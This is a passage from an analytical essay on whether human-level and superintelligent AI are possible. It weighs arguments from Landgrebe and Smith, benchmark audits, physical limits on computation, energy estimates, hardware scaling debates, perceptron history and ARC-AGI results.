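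If so, the question is whether AGI requires a model of a brain at all. In Rapaport's terms, a program simulates a process if it produces the same results, and emulates it if it also produces them in the same way. For example, two programs may sort the same list correctly using different procedures. He thinks AGI only requires simulating human cognition, and only well enough to fall within the range of human ability. Landgrebe and Smith's third premise rules this out by assuming that emulation is the only way. Rapaport compares their argument to saying that people can reach the moon only by ladder, and that no ladder is long enough.

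Engineers also build many things they can't model completely. Rapaport points out that the book counts steam engines among the systems that mathematics can't fully analyse, but people built them anyway. Similarly, AlphaZero's developers didn't need a model of a human player's brain.

Another reason the book gives to expect approximate models to fail is that their results deviate exponentially from reality. As with the pinball, this does prevent anyone from predicting exactly what a particular brain will do. Simon replies that one can model a kind of thing without predicting any particular example of it. Meteorologists can't say far in advance which houses a hurricane will hit, but they can simulate one that behaves like a typical hurricane. Similarly, a simulated brain might soon start making different choices from the person it was based on and still be just as intelligent.

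Simon adds that a machine's intelligence might differ from human intelligence. His analogy is the SP-1200, a drum machine and sampler popular in the 1980s. It couldn't reproduce all the small variations in a human drummer's timing, but musicians still made music with it.

One might answer that a machine that doesn't copy a brain still has to act in a world full of complex systems. Simon asks what it means to say that humans cope with this world. Nobody can predict whether it will rain on a certain street at 3 p.m. a month from now, so a traveller packs both suntan lotion and an umbrella. Humans don't cope if coping means doing as well as they would with adequate models of the weather, the markets and other people. If it means getting by roughly as humans do, Landgrebe and Smith haven't shown that a machine would need such models.

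These objections show that there may be ways to build AGI that the argument doesn't rule out, just as a ladder may not be the only way to reach the moon in Rapaport's analogy. They don't show that anyone has found such a way or will succeed in building AGI.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Landgrebe and Smith also respond to people who see rising benchmark scores as evidence that AGI is coming. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real open-source projects. A model receives the project's code and a description of a problem, and has to write a fix. The fix counts as correct if it passes tests that the model can't see.

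In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark, for reasons given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). Its researchers had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent of them. In one case, the tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used a different name would fail.

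The researchers also found that, for some tasks, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce the original human fixes or exact details of the task descriptions. The models must have been trained on some of this material, a problem known as contamination.

Contamination inflates scores, but tests that reject correct fixes make them too low. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent, so bad tests may explain many of the remaining failures. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* raises the possibility that OpenAI had a strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better. But OpenAI published examples of the flaws, which other programmers can check.

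The audit undermines any argument that uses these scores to show how well models can program, especially if it relies on small gains near the top, but it doesn't show that the models can't program. Landgrebe and Smith agree that flawed benchmarks don't support their impossibility claim, and they say the same about their similar criticisms of other benchmarks.

They also point out that leading models scored only about 23 per cent on the newer SWE-bench Pro benchmark when it came out, compared with over 70 per cent for similar models on SWE-bench Verified. They caution that the newer benchmark's harder tasks explain some of the gap. But the 23 per cent figure was already out of date when they wrote. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI also estimates that about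 30 per cent of these tasks are broken, and no longer recommends the benchmark.

Broken tasks alone can't explain this rise. If 30 of every 100 tasks are broken, models at first passed at most 23 of the 70 sound ones, or about a third. Later they passed about 80 of the 100. Even if those included every broken task, they passed at least 50 of the 70 sound ones, or about 72 per cent. Contamination may account for some of the gain, although OpenAI's earlier checks found much less of it in SWE-bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified.

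Landgrebe and Smith predict that models will fail on tests that developers can't optimise for and that are constantly renewed with material absent from the training data. Such tests would be a better check on their view than a fixed set of public tasks. But they are also confident that any evaluation that detects reliable performance under changing conditions would itself become a target for optimisation. If they are right, they could always attribute a high score to optimisation, and it is hard to see what result would count against them.

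## How much intelligence physical law allows

Physics limits what any computer can do, whatever its design, and several of these limits have exact formulas. Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility claim, however, does not rest on any law of physics.

### Limits on energy, speed, memory and communication

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least energy that erasing one bit requires. A bit may hold 0 or 1 before the erasure and always holds 0 afterwards, so the number of states the memory could be in falls by half. This lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At temperature T, the memory therefore gives off heat of at least

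E = kT ln 2.

Landauer's minimum, the least heat that erasing one bit can release, is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature. In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues stored a bit in the position of a microscopic bead, which a laser held in one of two places. When they erased the bit slowly, the heat released came close to this minimum.

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so a 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, and the gate erases the information about which one it was. A gate that also outputs enough to reconstruct its inputs erases nothing, and Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can carry out any computation in reversible steps like this. Landauer's argument sets no minimum energy for such steps.

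The limit on speed comes from quantum mechanics. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in 1998 that a system with average energy E above its lowest possible energy needs a time of at least h/4E to change into a fully distinguishable state, where h is Planck's constant. It can therefore make at most 4E/h such changes a second. In "Ultimate physical limits to computation" (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd applied this to a kilogram of matter, counting all the energy in its mass:

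4 × (9.0 × 10¹⁶ J) ÷ (6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ J s) ≈ 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

The machine has to contain this energy but doesn't have to use it up. Lloyd's version packs the kilogram into one litre as radiation at several hundred million degrees, and nobody knows how to build anything like it.

Jacob Bekenstein's bound of 1981 limits memory. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

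I = 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

bits, where ħ is h divided by 2π and c is the speed of light. For a sphere with about the mass and volume of a human brain, the bound is roughly 2.6 × 10⁴² bits.

Finally, no signal travels faster than light, which takes about 42 milliseconds to cover the Earth's diameter. Opposite sides of an Earth-sized computer could therefore exchange at most 12 questions and answers a second. Making a machine larger adds memory and processors but makes it slower to coordinate. The delay matters little in a machine the size of a building, because light travels 450 kilometres in the roughly 1.5 milliseconds a fast nerve fibre takes to carry a signal across the brain.

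### How far brains are from these limits

According to *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, the brain uses about 20 watts, less than a millionth of what the largest supercomputer uses. At Landauer's minimum energy per erasure, 20 watts would be enough to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

Estimates of how much the brain computes vary widely. In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (steps of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers) a second would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He thought it unlikely that more than 10²¹ would be needed. *Artificial Stupidity* cites an estimate by Nick Bostrom of at most 10¹⁷ operations a second, and adds that a machine might need fewer operations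 to do the same work, because evolution may not have found the best algorithms.

An arithmetic operation in an ordinary computer erases many bits. If it erases 1,000, a machine running at Landauer's minimum could perform 10¹⁵ operations a second on 3 milliwatts. It would need 0.3 watts for 10¹⁷ operations a second and about 2,900 watts for 10²¹, which is more than a brain uses but less than many electric showers use.

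The other limits are even further above the human level. Lloyd's figure is more than 10²⁹ times Carlsmith's upper one. A brain has perhaps 10¹⁵ connections between neurons, so even at ten bits each they would store less than a trillionth of a trillionth of what Bekenstein's bound allows. These laws therefore don't limit computation to anywhere near the human level, but a machine with more operations or memory would not necessarily be more intelligent, since a computer can waste any amount of either.

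### A no-go theorem that physicists read too broadly

One has to check a limit's premises, such as erasure in Landauer's argument, before treating the limit as final. The best-known failure to check premises in physics concerns a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann published in 1932.

In quantum mechanics, two particles that physicists have prepared in exactly the same way can give different results in the same measurement. Some physicists suspected that the particles differ in further properties, or "hidden variables", which determine the results. Von Neumann's theorem seemed to rule this out. One of its premises is that averages add up. For any measurable quantities A and B,

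average of (A + B) = average of A + average of B.

This is true in quantum mechanics. Von Neumann's proof also applies it to hypothetical states in which hidden variables fix every result. The average of a quantity in such a state is its one fixed value, so the values themselves have to add in the same way.

The spin of an electron shows why no assignment of fixed values can satisfy the premise that the value of a sum is the sum of the values. In suitable units, measuring spin along the x-axis gives +1 or −1, and so does measuring it along the y-axis. Quantum mechanics represents the sum of the two as √2 times the spin along the diagonal between them, so measuring the sum gives +√2 or −√2. But two numbers that are each +1 or −1 can only add up to −2, 0 or 2.

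The mathematics is correct, but Grete Hermann, a mathematician and philosopher, objected in 1935 that nothing justifies the premise for states with hidden variables. Few physicists noticed her objection. John Bell made a similar one in a 1966 paper. To measure spin along the diagonal, an experimenter turns the magnet to a new angle, which isn't the same as measuring along x and y and adding the results. There is no reason the individual values should add up, even though the averages over many particles must.

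David Bohm had already published a counterexample in 1952, a theory with hidden variables that makes the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics. In his theory, distant particles can affect each other instantly. Given some further assumptions, Bell's own theorem of 1964 shows that a theory must allow such influences to match quantum mechanics, so it does not rule out Bohm's theory either.

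Historians disagree about whose mistake this was. Jeffrey Bub (2010) and Dennis Dieks (2017) argue that von Neumann claimed to exclude only hidden-variable theories that keep quantum mechanics' way of representing physical quantities. On that reading, his theorem is sound and his readers applied it too broadly. People can make the same mistake with a physical limit on computers by applying it to machines that don't meet its premises.

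### Quantum computers and uncomputable problems

Some people have mistakenly expected quantum physics to remove limits that it leaves in place. *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence* (Grabowska and Gunia, 2024) criticises the idea that quantum computers could perform "hypercomputation", which means solving problems that no Turing machine can solve, such as the halting problem.

An ordinary computer with enough time and memory can compute anything a quantum computer can by simulating it, although the simulation may be extremely slow. Describing n quantum bits takes up to 2ⁿ numbers, or about 10¹⁵ for n = 50. No one can read out all those numbers, because measuring 50 quantum bits yields only 50 ordinary bits.

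For some problems, such as finding the prime factors of a large number, the best known quantum method is exponentially faster than any known ordinary one. Grabowska and Gunia accept this, and conclude in their abstract that superintelligence won't come solely through quantum technologies. In their introduction they go further, arguing that quantum computers "cannot contribute" to superintelligence at all because physics limits computing power. That doesn't follow, since a faster way to simulate molecules might well help an AI system design drugs, even though it solves nothing uncomputable. There is also no evidence that human brains solve uncomputable problems, so a machine presumably doesn't have to do so to outperform them.

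### Brains as an existence proof

Since brains exist, the laws of nature permit human-level intelligence in an object that weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on 20 watts. They also permit it in a machine only if people could in principle reproduce whatever makes brains intelligent. Chalmers (2010) defends this assumption in *The Singularity* by arguing that the brain is a machine, as every other organ seems to be, in the sense of a system of law-governed parts that interact in law-governed ways.

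This broad sense of "machine" lets Chalmers avoid several famous objections. Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures, and Hubert Dreyfus denied that the brain works by following symbolic rules. Chalmers replies that if they are right, people might build artificial systems that use the same processes. If the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle is true, an ordinary or quantum computer would be sufficient, but his argument doesn't need the principle.

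John Searle argued that a computer could behave just like a person yet understand nothing. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone, since a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood them. He leaves open the objection that a non-physical mind might influence the brain in ways nobody could reproduce, though he sees little evidence for it.

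AI Impacts (2022) points out that if "human-level" means doing every job as well as the people who are best at it, no single brain is an example, because nobody can do that. A brain may have room for the knowledge of only one career, and if so, a machine that could pursue any career might have to be far larger and more expensive. AI Impacts therefore uses the whole human population as its existence proof, since people can collectively do every job. It counts the cost of a task as the labour of whoever does it, not the cost of maintaining all of humanity.

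The existence of a brain, or of a population of brains, does not show how to build such a machine. AI Impacts compares this to the exact configuration of the water in Niagara Falls ten minutes ago, which is obviously physically possible but may be forever intractable to reproduce deliberately. A less extreme example is a cryptographic hash function. Someone who has only the output knows that a message produced it, but may have no practical way to find one that does.

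AI Impacts thinks intelligence is unlike the waterfall, because many different arrangements of particles would produce it, so nobody needs to put every particle in a particular place. AI systems also already perform some of the same tasks as brains. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on evidence about AI systems as well as on the existence of brains.

The brain's existence also doesn't establish when a machine could match it, or at what price. The brain runs on 20 watts, but that figure excludes the resources needed to discover a design. The first machine to match a brain may also use more power. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* considers an AI that runs an economy through remotely controlled robots, and grants that the story "basically falls apart" if each robot needs 10,000 high-end GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. At about 700 watts per chip, each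 robot would need about 7 megawatts.

### Evolution and selection effects

In a second argument, Chalmers tries to show that making human-level intelligence is also feasible. Evolution produced it without intelligence or foresight, so people, who have both, should be able to produce it much faster.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a gap in such arguments in "How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?" (2012). Suppose that intelligent life evolves on one suitable planet in a thousand, or on only one in 10²⁰. If the universe is big enough, it contains intelligent beings in either case, and all of them will find that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet. Evolution's success on Earth therefore doesn't show which case is ours. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

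The strength of this objection depends on how people should reason about their own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, they should reason as if they were randomly selected from all possible observers, which favours hypotheses with more observers. If two hypotheses are otherwise equally likely and one implies a million times as many beings like us, that one becomes a million times more probable than the other. This favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, which removes the objection. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly selected only from the observers who actually exist, and the objection still has some force.

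Shulman and Bostrom then look for evidence that the selection effect distorts less. Octopuses and crows solve hard problems, and much of their intelligence evolved separately from ours. Human observers would have existed even if octopuses had never become intelligent, so octopus intelligence is some evidence that certain kinds of intelligence evolve without extraordinary luck. It isn't evidence about anything that happened before the last common ancestor of octopuses and humans, such as the origin of nerve cells.

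If human intelligence required several very improbable evolutionary steps, then on the rare planets where they all happened, they should tend to be spread out over the time the planet was habitable. Life on Earth is around four billion years old, but nervous systems appeared only about 600 million years ago. This suggests that few such steps occurred between the first nervous systems and humans.

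Shulman and Bostrom conclude that these replies defuse the objection wholly or moderately, depending on which theory of selection effects is right. Even so, engineers couldn't simply rerun evolution on a computer. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom estimates that simulating a billion years of evolving nervous systems within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second. Lloyd's kilogram could easily do this, but a supercomputer performing 10¹⁸ operations a second is ten trillion times too slow for even the lower figure. Engineers would have to find shortcuts, and their foresight may help them do so.

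The selection effect weakens claims that intelligence is easy to produce. It doesn't affect the claim that physical law permits intelligence, because a brain that arose by incredible luck obeys the same laws as any other. The effect also makes Guerzhoy's dilemma about P and NP less severe. If human-level language did require an exponentially unlikely event, only beings for whom that event had happened would be able to wonder about it.

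### From human level to far above it

The existence of human-level intelligence shows that it is possible, but doesn't show that superintelligence is. Chalmers distinguishes AI, which is at least as intelligent as an average human, from AI+, which is more intelligent than any human. He uses AI++ for systems as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers argues for the step from AI to AI+ by saying that people will probably create AI by an "extendible" method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Programs and learning algorithms usually have room for improvement. Biological reproduction also produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible, because better sex doesn't produce more intelligent babies. Copying a brain into a computer isn't obviously extendible either, because a more accurate copy is still only as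 intelligent as the original. Used most directly as an existence proof, the brain therefore supports only the possibility of human-level AI, and claims about greater intelligence need additional reasons.

Humans don't seem to be near the limit of intelligence that physical law allows. Chalmers considers the possibilities that we are as intelligent as any system could be, or that there is no easy path from minds like ours to more intelligent ones, and finds neither very plausible. AI Impacts knows of no reason to think that brains are close to the limits of intelligence. That isn't strong evidence by itself, and AI Impacts concedes that it hasn't seen a careful accounting of the room for improvement.

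Better evidence that physical law allows greater than human intelligence comes from the particular constraints on brains. A human head has to fit through the birth canal and the body has to feed the brain, whereas a computer can fill a warehouse. In a comparison AI Impacts takes from Carlsmith and Bostrom, neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer processors run at about two billion cycles a second, and optical signals are about a million times faster than nerve impulses. A processor cycle accomplishes much less than people might think from this comparison, but the figures do show that the brain's components are far slower than physics allows.

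How much this proves depends on the kind of superintelligence. Grabowska and Gunia list three kinds that Bostrom distinguishes. The physical case is strongest for speed superintelligence, a system that does what a human mind does but much faster. A machine that reproduced a good scientist's thinking a thousand times faster would do a year's thinking in under nine hours and, at the brain's energy efficiency, would use 20 kilowatts. Collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller minds. Large organisations are already a partial example, since they do things no individual could. But at some tasks an organisation isn't much better than its best member, and adding people often makes it slower.

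Human brains are weaker evidence for the possibility of quality superintelligence, which would think better and not only faster or in greater numbers, than for the other kinds. Programs that play Go far better than any human show that people are well below the limit in that game. But people already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and more intelligence would help them little in choosing lunch from a menu. It is reasonable to expect science, engineering and strategy to be more like Go, but this is an extrapolation from particular cases, and physics has no theorem about how much better than Einstein a physicist could be.

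AI Impacts uses "superhuman AI" to mean systems that together reach human level on virtually all tasks and substantially exceed it on some. This is less than a superintelligent agent requires, so its claim is easier to establish.

Chalmers bases the step to AI++ on his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines designs a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent, then after 49 generations the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as at the start. If returns diminish instead, so that the gain starts at 10 per cent and halves with each generation, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent.

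Nobody knows which pattern is closer to the truth, and "10 per cent more intelligent" has no agreed meaning. Chalmers says this thesis is the most promising one for an opponent to deny. If it is false, physical law could still permit superintelligent machines that no chain of self-improving machines would reach.

### Stiefel and Coggan on energy

The neuroscientists Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that a superintelligence would need far more power than any country produces. They calculate the power with a formula that they call the Erasi equation:

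E(ASI) = E(brain) × f × G × s.

Here E(brain) is the power of one brain, which the paper puts at 12 watts, and f is how many times more efficient brains are than computers. G is the number of humans the machine has to outperform, and s is the factor by which it has to outperform them. The paper sets s at 3 because a human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's.

The result depends almost entirely on f, which Stiefel and Coggan estimate using the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in great biological detail.

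1. Simulating 10 million neurons required 270 kilowatts.
2. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, so by simple scaling it would require 2.7 gigawatts.
3. The simulation took more than eight hours to reproduce one second of brain activity, so it ran about 30,000 times too slowly. Correcting for this multiplies the power by 30,000.

They arrive at f = 2.7 × 10¹³, which is four times too high even on their own assumptions. They divide 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts and get 9 × 10⁸ instead of 2.25 × 10⁸, but a factor of four hardly matters here.

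The equation gives about 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts with G = 8 billion, for everyone on Earth, and 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts with G = 1. The second figure is about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States in 2022. Only that figure is relevant to most definitions of superintelligence, which require a machine to outperform the best humans, not all of humanity combined.

The larger problem is that f measures the energy needed to simulate how neurons work, not the energy needed to do what people use them for. By the same method, a machine that multiplies two numbers as a person does would need around 10¹⁴ joules for each second of thought, while a pocket calculator can do it on a small solar cell. Stiefel and Coggan anticipate this objection, agreeing that a machine doesn't have to copy the brain's biology but insisting that it must carry out the same amount of computation, just as pulling a cart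 takes the same work whether an ox or a car does it. Mechanics provides a way to calculate the work for the cart, but nobody has an equivalent for thinking, and the calculator shows that the amount of computation can differ enormously between methods.

If Carlsmith's estimates are right, the power demand is far lower. By Stiefel and Coggan's figures, the Frontier supercomputer uses 21 megawatts for 1.685 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that efficiency, 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 12 kilowatts, and 10²¹ would take about 12 gigawatts. Stiefel and Coggan allow that avoiding precise biological detail might improve efficiency a thousandfold, though they say this wouldn't solve the problem. With that improvement and G = 1, their own equation gives 970 gigawatts, which is less than American generating capacity. Yet they claim that any reasonable assumptions would put the demand orders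 of magnitude above what a large industrial country can supply.

The argument also does not rest on a law of nature, because physical law evidently permits f = 1, the efficiency of a brain. At that efficiency, a machine three times as capable as one person would use 36 watts, and one three times as capable as all of humanity would use 288 gigawatts, about a quarter of American generating capacity.

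Stiefel and Coggan think superintelligence is impossible with present semiconductor technology but not in principle, and they suggest that machines made of organic molecules might work. They also mention reversible computing, although they doubt that it could be fast enough. Their wording elsewhere is stronger. A preprint version, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, calls the result a "hard limit", and the journal version attributes it to the "basic thermodynamics of computation". However, their calculation does not use Landauer's formula and is instead based on measurements of one kind of program on one kind of hardware.

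### Dettmers, Fu and the future of chips

Tim Dettmers is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University known for methods of running large AI models on cheap hardware. In "Why AGI Will Not Happen" (December 2025), he complains that people discuss superintelligence as a purely abstract idea and forget that computation is physical. He does favour using AI, and wrote a month later that agents should produce more than 90 per cent of code and text. He added that an AI model had written over 95 per cent of this essay from his dictation.

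His physical argument is about moving data. A processor can only work on information that is close to it, and fetching information from further away takes longer. Chips therefore have several caches, small stores of memory near the processor. The larger ones use the same technology as the smallest but are slower, because signals have further to travel. As transistors shrink, the efficiency of arithmetic improves faster than that of moving data, so most of the area of a modern chip is now memory. Adding arithmetic units would achieve little, because the memory couldn't supply them with data.

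The speed of light limits how fast a machine can move information. Light travels only 15 centimetres in one cycle of a processor running at two billion cycles a second, and signals on a chip are slower. This limit sets a minimum delay for any given distance, but it doesn't determine how much intelligence a machine with such delays can have. The brain also has to move information, and its signals are far slower than a chip's.

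Dettmers's other claims are about present technology. He says GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and that later gains came from features that designers can add only once, such as arithmetic with 16-bit, then 8-bit, then 4-bit numbers. He expects improvements in how engineers connect chips to run out in 2026 or 2027. He also thinks steady progress in any field requires exponentially growing resources. Better GPUs used to offset this growth, and without them he expects AI models to keep scaling up for only one or two more years.

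If all this is correct, AI progress will become much more expensive. AI could still pass the human level first, because diminishing returns don't show where human intelligence lies on the curve. Dettmers's argument against runaway self-improvement is in effect a denial of Chalmers's proportionality thesis, and it is more persuasive as that than as a proof that AGI will never exist. AGI is also less likely under his definition, which requires it to do physical work, because he thinks data for training robots will remain too expensive.

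He does claim that human intelligence has reached a physical limit. If our brains were any bigger, he says, a pregnant woman couldn't digest enough food for her own brain and the baby's. Even if that is true, the limit applies only to animals that have to eat and give birth, while the operators of a data centre can buy more electricity. This supports AI Impacts's point that brains developed under constraints that machines don't share.

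Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, replied that present hardware has plenty of unused capacity. According to a summary in *Research POV* (2025), published by Together AI, where Fu is a vice-president, leading training runs often use only about 20 per cent of their chips' peak arithmetic. When the finished models answer questions, the figure is often below 10 per cent. Fu added that existing models were trained on older hardware, so they don't yet show what the newest clusters of more than 100,000 chips can do.

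On the first point, raising chip utilization from 20 to 100 per cent would make training five times as fast, but full utilization isn't realistic. If each further step of progress takes ten times the resources, as Dettmers's view of diminishing returns might suggest, a fivefold gain would cover about seven-tenths of one step. The memory bottleneck may also be one reason the chips are underused. However, Fu only has to show that the gains haven't ended, not that they will go on forever, and larger clusters and better software could both add to the fivefold gain.

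The two debated their essays in January 2026. The description of The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026) presents the dispute as one about how much more performance engineers can gain. It also mentions alternatives to current chips and to the transformer, the network design behind most language models. Dettmers considers the transformer close to physically optimal. Evidence about chips and training runs can settle much of this dispute, but not Dettmers's claim that AGI will never happen, because that claim, like Landgrebe and Smith's, also covers future methods.

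In an online comment he wrote as a doctoral student, tim_dettmers claimed that the brain packs far more computation into its volume than any classical computer ever will. He argued that silicon built that densely would overheat, and that nobody could manufacture it reliably even with perfect cooling. He may be right about silicon, but the brain already computes that densely on 20 watts, so physical law allows it.

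## What failed methods show about later ones

Dettmers extends the limits of present chips and networks to everything that may replace them. Many people reasoned the same way about neural networks after 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book of theorems about an early learning machine. The theorems are correct, but they apply to fewer kinds of machines than many readers thought.

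### The perceptron and exclusive-or

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt proposed the perceptron in 1957 as a simple model of the brain. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018) reports that Rosenblatt expected such devices to eventually form concepts, translate languages and sort military intelligence.

In its simplest form, a perceptron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It outputs 1 if the total is greater than a threshold, and 0 otherwise. It learns by adjusting the weights and the threshold after each mistake.

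Exclusive-or is the task of outputting 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose a perceptron with weights w₁ and w₂ could do this:

- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ t.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ > t.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ > t.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

The second and third conditions give w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t isn't negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the fourth condition. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so more training or a faster machine can't help.

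A hidden layer of units between the inputs and the output solves the problem. One hidden unit outputs 1 if the inputs add up to more than 0.5, which means at least one input is 1. Another outputs 1 if they add up to more than 1.5, which means both are 1. The output unit subtracts the second result from the first and outputs 1 if the difference is greater than 0.5, which happens exactly when one input is 1 and the other is 0.

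Minsky and Papert proved more general results about perceptrons that take a weighted vote of fixed detectors, each of which covers part of a picture. For example, such a perceptron can tell whether the number of black dots is odd or even only if at least one detector covers the whole picture. Exclusive-or is the same task with only two dots.

### How people read the theorems

Researchers already knew that networks with hidden layers could compute exclusive-or, because Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943 that networks of threshold units can compute any logical function of their inputs. Researchers lacked a good way to train such networks. When the output is wrong, Rosenblatt's rule specifies how to change the weights of the output unit, but not which hidden unit caused the error.

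In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert proved limits on one design. They wrote that, in their "intuitive judgment", extending perceptrons to many layers would be "sterile", and that confirming or rejecting this judgment was an important research problem. People who took the book to show that neural networks were a dead end treated the judgment as if it had also been proved.

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a training method called backpropagation, which others had worked out earlier. It replaces the sharp threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the error. Calculus can then be used to find which way to adjust each weight, working backwards from the output. Networks trained this way learned exclusive-or and much else. This did not contradict Minsky and Papert's theorems, which had never covered these networks.

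Historians disagree about how much the book delayed this work. Chauvet calls it the "death spell" for Rosenblatt's idea. *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (Olazaran, 1993) describes the training of multilayer networks as a "reverse salient", the lagging part that holds back a whole technology. Olazaran later argued that the official reading of the debate, that researchers had to abandon neural networks, grew out of the rise of symbolic AI, a rival approach in which programs manipulate explicit symbols and rules. Its proponents needed to establish it as legitimate. After neural networks revived in the late 1980s, people rewrote the official history.

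Papert (1988) complained that the standard version cast him in "a romantic story" with echoes of a fairy tale. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *The Perceptron Controversy* suggests a more mundane cause of delay, that early hardware for large neural networks would have been unaffordable. If so, large networks would have been impractical until chips became cheaper, even if Minsky and Papert had never written their book.

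### What ten failures prove

Failed attempts are still evidence, and a simple calculation shows how much. Suppose we think there is a 50 per cent chance that a method can work. If it can, each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, independently of the others. If it can't, every attempt fails. The probability of ten failures in a row is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, if the method can work, and 1 if it can't. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that the method can work falls to

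(0.5 × 0.35) ÷ (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.26.

So ten failures lower the probability from 50 to about 26 per cent, and forty would lower it to about 1.5 per cent. But if each attempt had only a 1 per cent chance of success, ten failures would leave it at about 47 per cent. These figures also assume that the attempts are independent. If all ten teams used the same faulty part, their failures might provide little more evidence than a single failure.

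The 26 per cent figure applies only to the method people tried. For example, failures to train hidden layers with Rosenblatt's rule were hardly evidence about backpropagation, because they were likely whether or not backpropagation worked.

Similarly, suppose the method needs a thousand times more computing power than any of the ten attempts used. All ten would then have failed whether or not the method works at that scale, so the probability that it does is still 50 per cent.

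The failure of one method is a reason to expect another to fail if both face the same obstacle. Inventors have tried very different designs for perpetual motion machines, and all of them failed because energy is conserved. Anyone who argues from past failures that a new method will fail therefore needs a reason to think that it faces the same obstacle.

### Puzzles that language models could not solve

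In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to test whether machines could solve unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid.

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers scaled up base language models by a factor of more than 10,000 between 2020 and early 2024, while the best scores stayed around 34 per cent. A base model continues a text without first working through the problem at length. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 76 per cent at an estimated $200 a puzzle and 88 per cent at $20,000.

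Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation, the organisation that now runs the tests, had meanwhile prepared a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2. They tested candidate puzzles on 407 people and kept only those that at least two people solved. In May 2025 o3 scored 3.0 per cent on the new set at its medium setting. Chollet and colleagues don't generally treat scores below 5 per cent as meaningful, so o3 had failed almost completely. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5 per cent.

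The pattern repeated with ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with simple games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has to discover both the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with humans, so blind trial and error scores poorly. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported that people could solve all the games, while the best AI system scored 0.50 per cent at the March 2026 release. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness, the software that connects every company's model to the test through the same minimal interface.

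The claims that language models couldn't solve ARC-AGI-2, made in May 2025, or play these games, made in March 2026, were right about the models of the time, but neither was a reliable guide to models a year later. ARC Prize, which designed the games, had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. With a harness suited to it, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels.

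### What changed besides scale

Larger models alone don't explain these gains. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that the latest base models still did poorly on the original 2019 puzzles in March 2026. The main change was that systems did extra work during the test. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the year's theme as the "refinement loop", in which a system proposes a solution, checks it and tries to improve it.

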